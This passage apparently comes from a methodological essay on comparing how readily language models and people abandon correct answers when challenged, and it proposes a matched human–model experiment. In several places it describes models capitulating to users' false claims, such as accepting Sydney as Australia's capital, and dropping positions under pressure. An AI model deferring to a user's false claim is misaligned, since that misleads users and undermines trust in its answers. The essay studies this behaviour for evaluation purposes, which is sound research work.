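The form of the challenge also favors the models. People faced GPT-4.5, which could respond to their doubts and invent evidence, while the models faced a scripted user who carried on whatever they said. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, replacing the conversation with a one-line message cut the rate at which people gave up a confident correct answer from 42% to 17%. The scoring favors the models too, because a model could hedge without being counted as giving way, whereas a person who had become unsure still had to pick one of two options.

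The 61% is also imprecise. It comes from roughly 30 people, so the true rate could easily be 17 points higher or lower. The adviser disagreed with about half of the 123 participants in their first conversation, and only about half of those had been right. This imprecision wouldn't close the gap, but it is a reason not to calculate a ratio from the figure.

Other results from the same two teams reverse the order. Yang and colleagues' models accepted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles the models couldn't solve. Jones and colleagues' participants gave up a confident correct answer only 6% of the time after a one-line message from an assistant that feedback had shown was always wrong. Comparing these two figures would make people look about six times as firm as models, but that comparison would be just as unfair. Models may well be firmer than people on plain facts, but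 comparing 1.3% with 61% can't establish that.

### Choosing a human reference

Each kind of human experiment suits a different test of models, and none is a complete match.

| Human experiments | Model test they fit best | What remains unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion persuasion | A model rates a contested statement before and after a persuasive conversation | Developers may have trained the model to stay neutral, and no answer is wrong |
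| Conformity | A model reads several other participants' answers to an easy question | People sit with the others and may fear embarrassment, while a model reads a list |
| Repeated questioning | A user says the model has made a mistake and asks again | People are recalling a story they heard once, and the interviewer has authority over them |
| Advice | A model sees another party's answer and learns how accurate that party is | Most people give numerical estimates, so researchers measure distance moved and not switches |
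| Argued factual questions | A user argues for another answer over several turns | Lucky first answers, and persuaders who differ in skill and honesty |
| Correction of false beliefs | A user correctly disputes a wrong answer | People may have held the belief for years, and the experiments measure no capitulation |

When the user gives reasons, the best human comparison comes from studies in which people argue about factual questions, especially if the researchers could tell lucky answers from understood ones. When the user asks "Are you sure?", repeated questioning is a closer match, as in the Gudjonsson scale. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* describes a version of the scale with 15 leading questions and five neutral ones.

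The scale separates two tendencies that tests of models often mix. Besides the "shift" score for changed answers, it has a "yield" score, which counts the leading questions a person goes along with. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, gave it to 560 students and found that yield and shift formed separate factors. Questions with a built-in false assumption, like those Tang and colleagues used, test something like yield in a model's first reply, while a bare challenge tests something closer to shift. A yield score is therefore not a suitable human reference for a model's flip rate.

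With a little more detail, existing data from the scale could provide capitulation and repair rates. Suppose people can only accept or reject each leading question. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the number they accept the first and second time, and let *n* be the number of leading questions on which their answer changes. The number of correct rejections they abandon is

(*n* + *y*₂ − *y*₁)/2.

Someone who accepts five of 15 leading questions at first and seven later, changing six of those 15 answers, has abandoned four of ten correct rejections and corrected two of five mistakes. Both rates are 40%, so this person changes answers often but is as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a mistake. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* notes that the usual shift score also includes changes on the neutral questions, so it wouldn't be enough for this calculation.

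Opinion studies need a different adjustment, because they often include people who already agree with the persuader. In the early conversations of Jones and colleagues' third experiment, confidence moved 53 points toward the adviser's answer when the adviser disagreed with the person and 8 points away from it when the adviser agreed. Averaging everyone together would make people look much harder to move than the 53-point shift suggests. Pushback on models always involves disagreement, so the human figure should come only from people who disagreed at the start.

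### A matched experiment

A fair test would begin by giving people and models the same large pool of checkable questions and recording each answer with a confidence rating. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a scale that would work for both. It showed a model the question and the model's own earlier answer, then offered ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

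A single confidence rating isn't enough to show that a person knows an answer. Defays cites an experiment by Leclercq in which people who rated their confidence twice on a six-level scale chose a different level more than half the time. Researchers should ask each question twice, some time apart or in separate sessions, and treat an answer as known only if it was correct and confident both times.

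Anyone comparing the two should also check what the confidence ratings mean. If a model is right 98% of the time when it says "Almost certain" and a person is right 55% of the time when they say it, their knowledge differs greatly even though their ratings match. It would be better to match answers by how often each subject is right at the confidence level they gave.

The questions a person can answer will differ from those a model can answer, so challenging each on its own set could leave the person defending state capitals and the model defending organic chemistry. The main comparison should use questions that both can answer. If a person can answer 90 of 300 questions, a model can answer 270, and 85 are common to both, the researchers would challenge both on those 85. A separate comparison could use questions that neither can answer confidently, to measure how much each defers when it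 lacks knowledge.

The model and the people must also face the same challenge at the same point in the conversation. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave the model Qwen3.5-27B false claims along with multiple-choice questions. A false claim with an argument did the most harm when it came before the question, raising the error rate from 1% to 67%. A claim without an argument did the most harm just before the model answered. Attributing the claim to an authority instead of another participant and phrasing it assertively each added 10 to 27 percentage points to the error rate.

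Researchers also can't correct for a difference in wording afterwards, because the same change can have opposite effects on different models. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), challenges that offered a factual correction raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 kept its claims by 22.8 points and lowered DeepSeek 7B's rate by 25.0 points.

People and models should receive true and false challenges in random order, some with a written argument and some without, and should be able to see their first answers. Both groups should be told the same thing about how often the challenger is right, because that determines when Bayes' rule favors switching. A random share of the questions should get a control message of similar length that repeats the question instead of challenging the answer.

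To separate informational from normative influence, half of the second answers should go to the challenger and half to a third party, with a promise that the challenger won't see those. This is straightforward with people, who remember the argument. A model in a fresh session has no record of it, so the third party's question should include the transcript of the dispute.

Comparing rates of rare errors takes a lot of data. To distinguish a human capitulation rate of 4% from a model's 1.3% with the usual 80% power, researchers would need about 550 independent answers from people and another 550 from the model. Ten answers from one person count as fewer than ten independent answers, because some people give way much more readily than others. For the same reason, researchers should report how many people gave way less often than the model.

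Finally, a comparison should specify which human population the model is being compared with, as *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Jones and colleagues' first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. A model that gave up its answers less often than these students did might still do so more often than their professors would.

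### Whether the model has a different job

A model and a person may treat the task differently even when they get identical questions and messages. Developers train chatbots to help users, while a participant in an experiment is usually trying to give their own best answer. If a model gives Sydney as Australia's capital after a user insists on it, the model may be doing a poor job of helping the user, which the participant was never asked to do.

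Researchers can test models and people in the same roles. They can tell a model that it is a quiz contestant and that only accuracy counts, and they can ask a person to staff a help desk and keep callers satisfied. Suppose models give way on 20% of questions as assistants and 8% as contestants, while people give way on 18% and 7%. Comparing the model as an assistant with the person as a contestant would suggest that models give way almost three times as often as people. Within the same role, the difference would be two percentage points for assistants and one for contestants.

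Some evidence suggests that a model's role can change how it responds to the same information. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gave models details about the user. With those details, models acting as advisers challenged the user's view of a problem more readily, while models in debates abandoned their positions more often.

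But an instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will take on the role. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), models had to interpret political statements charitably or critically. They couldn't stay charitable when a fact-check contradicted the statement, and changing the prompt didn't fix this. A model told to defend its first answer might likewise keep correct answers and drop wrong ones, which would make it look unusually good at recognizing true challenges.

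People don't always stay in their roles. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human advisers conceded in 39 of 614 conversations, while GPT-5 never did. Researchers would therefore have to check how well the people and the model followed their instructions before attributing any remaining difference to firmness.

Varying the role can show how much of a difference in flip rates comes from the role itself, but most users will still meet the model as an assistant. The most useful human comparison for that role may be someone who does similar work, such as a reference librarian who tells a visitor that Australia's capital is Canberra and hears, "No, it's Sydney."
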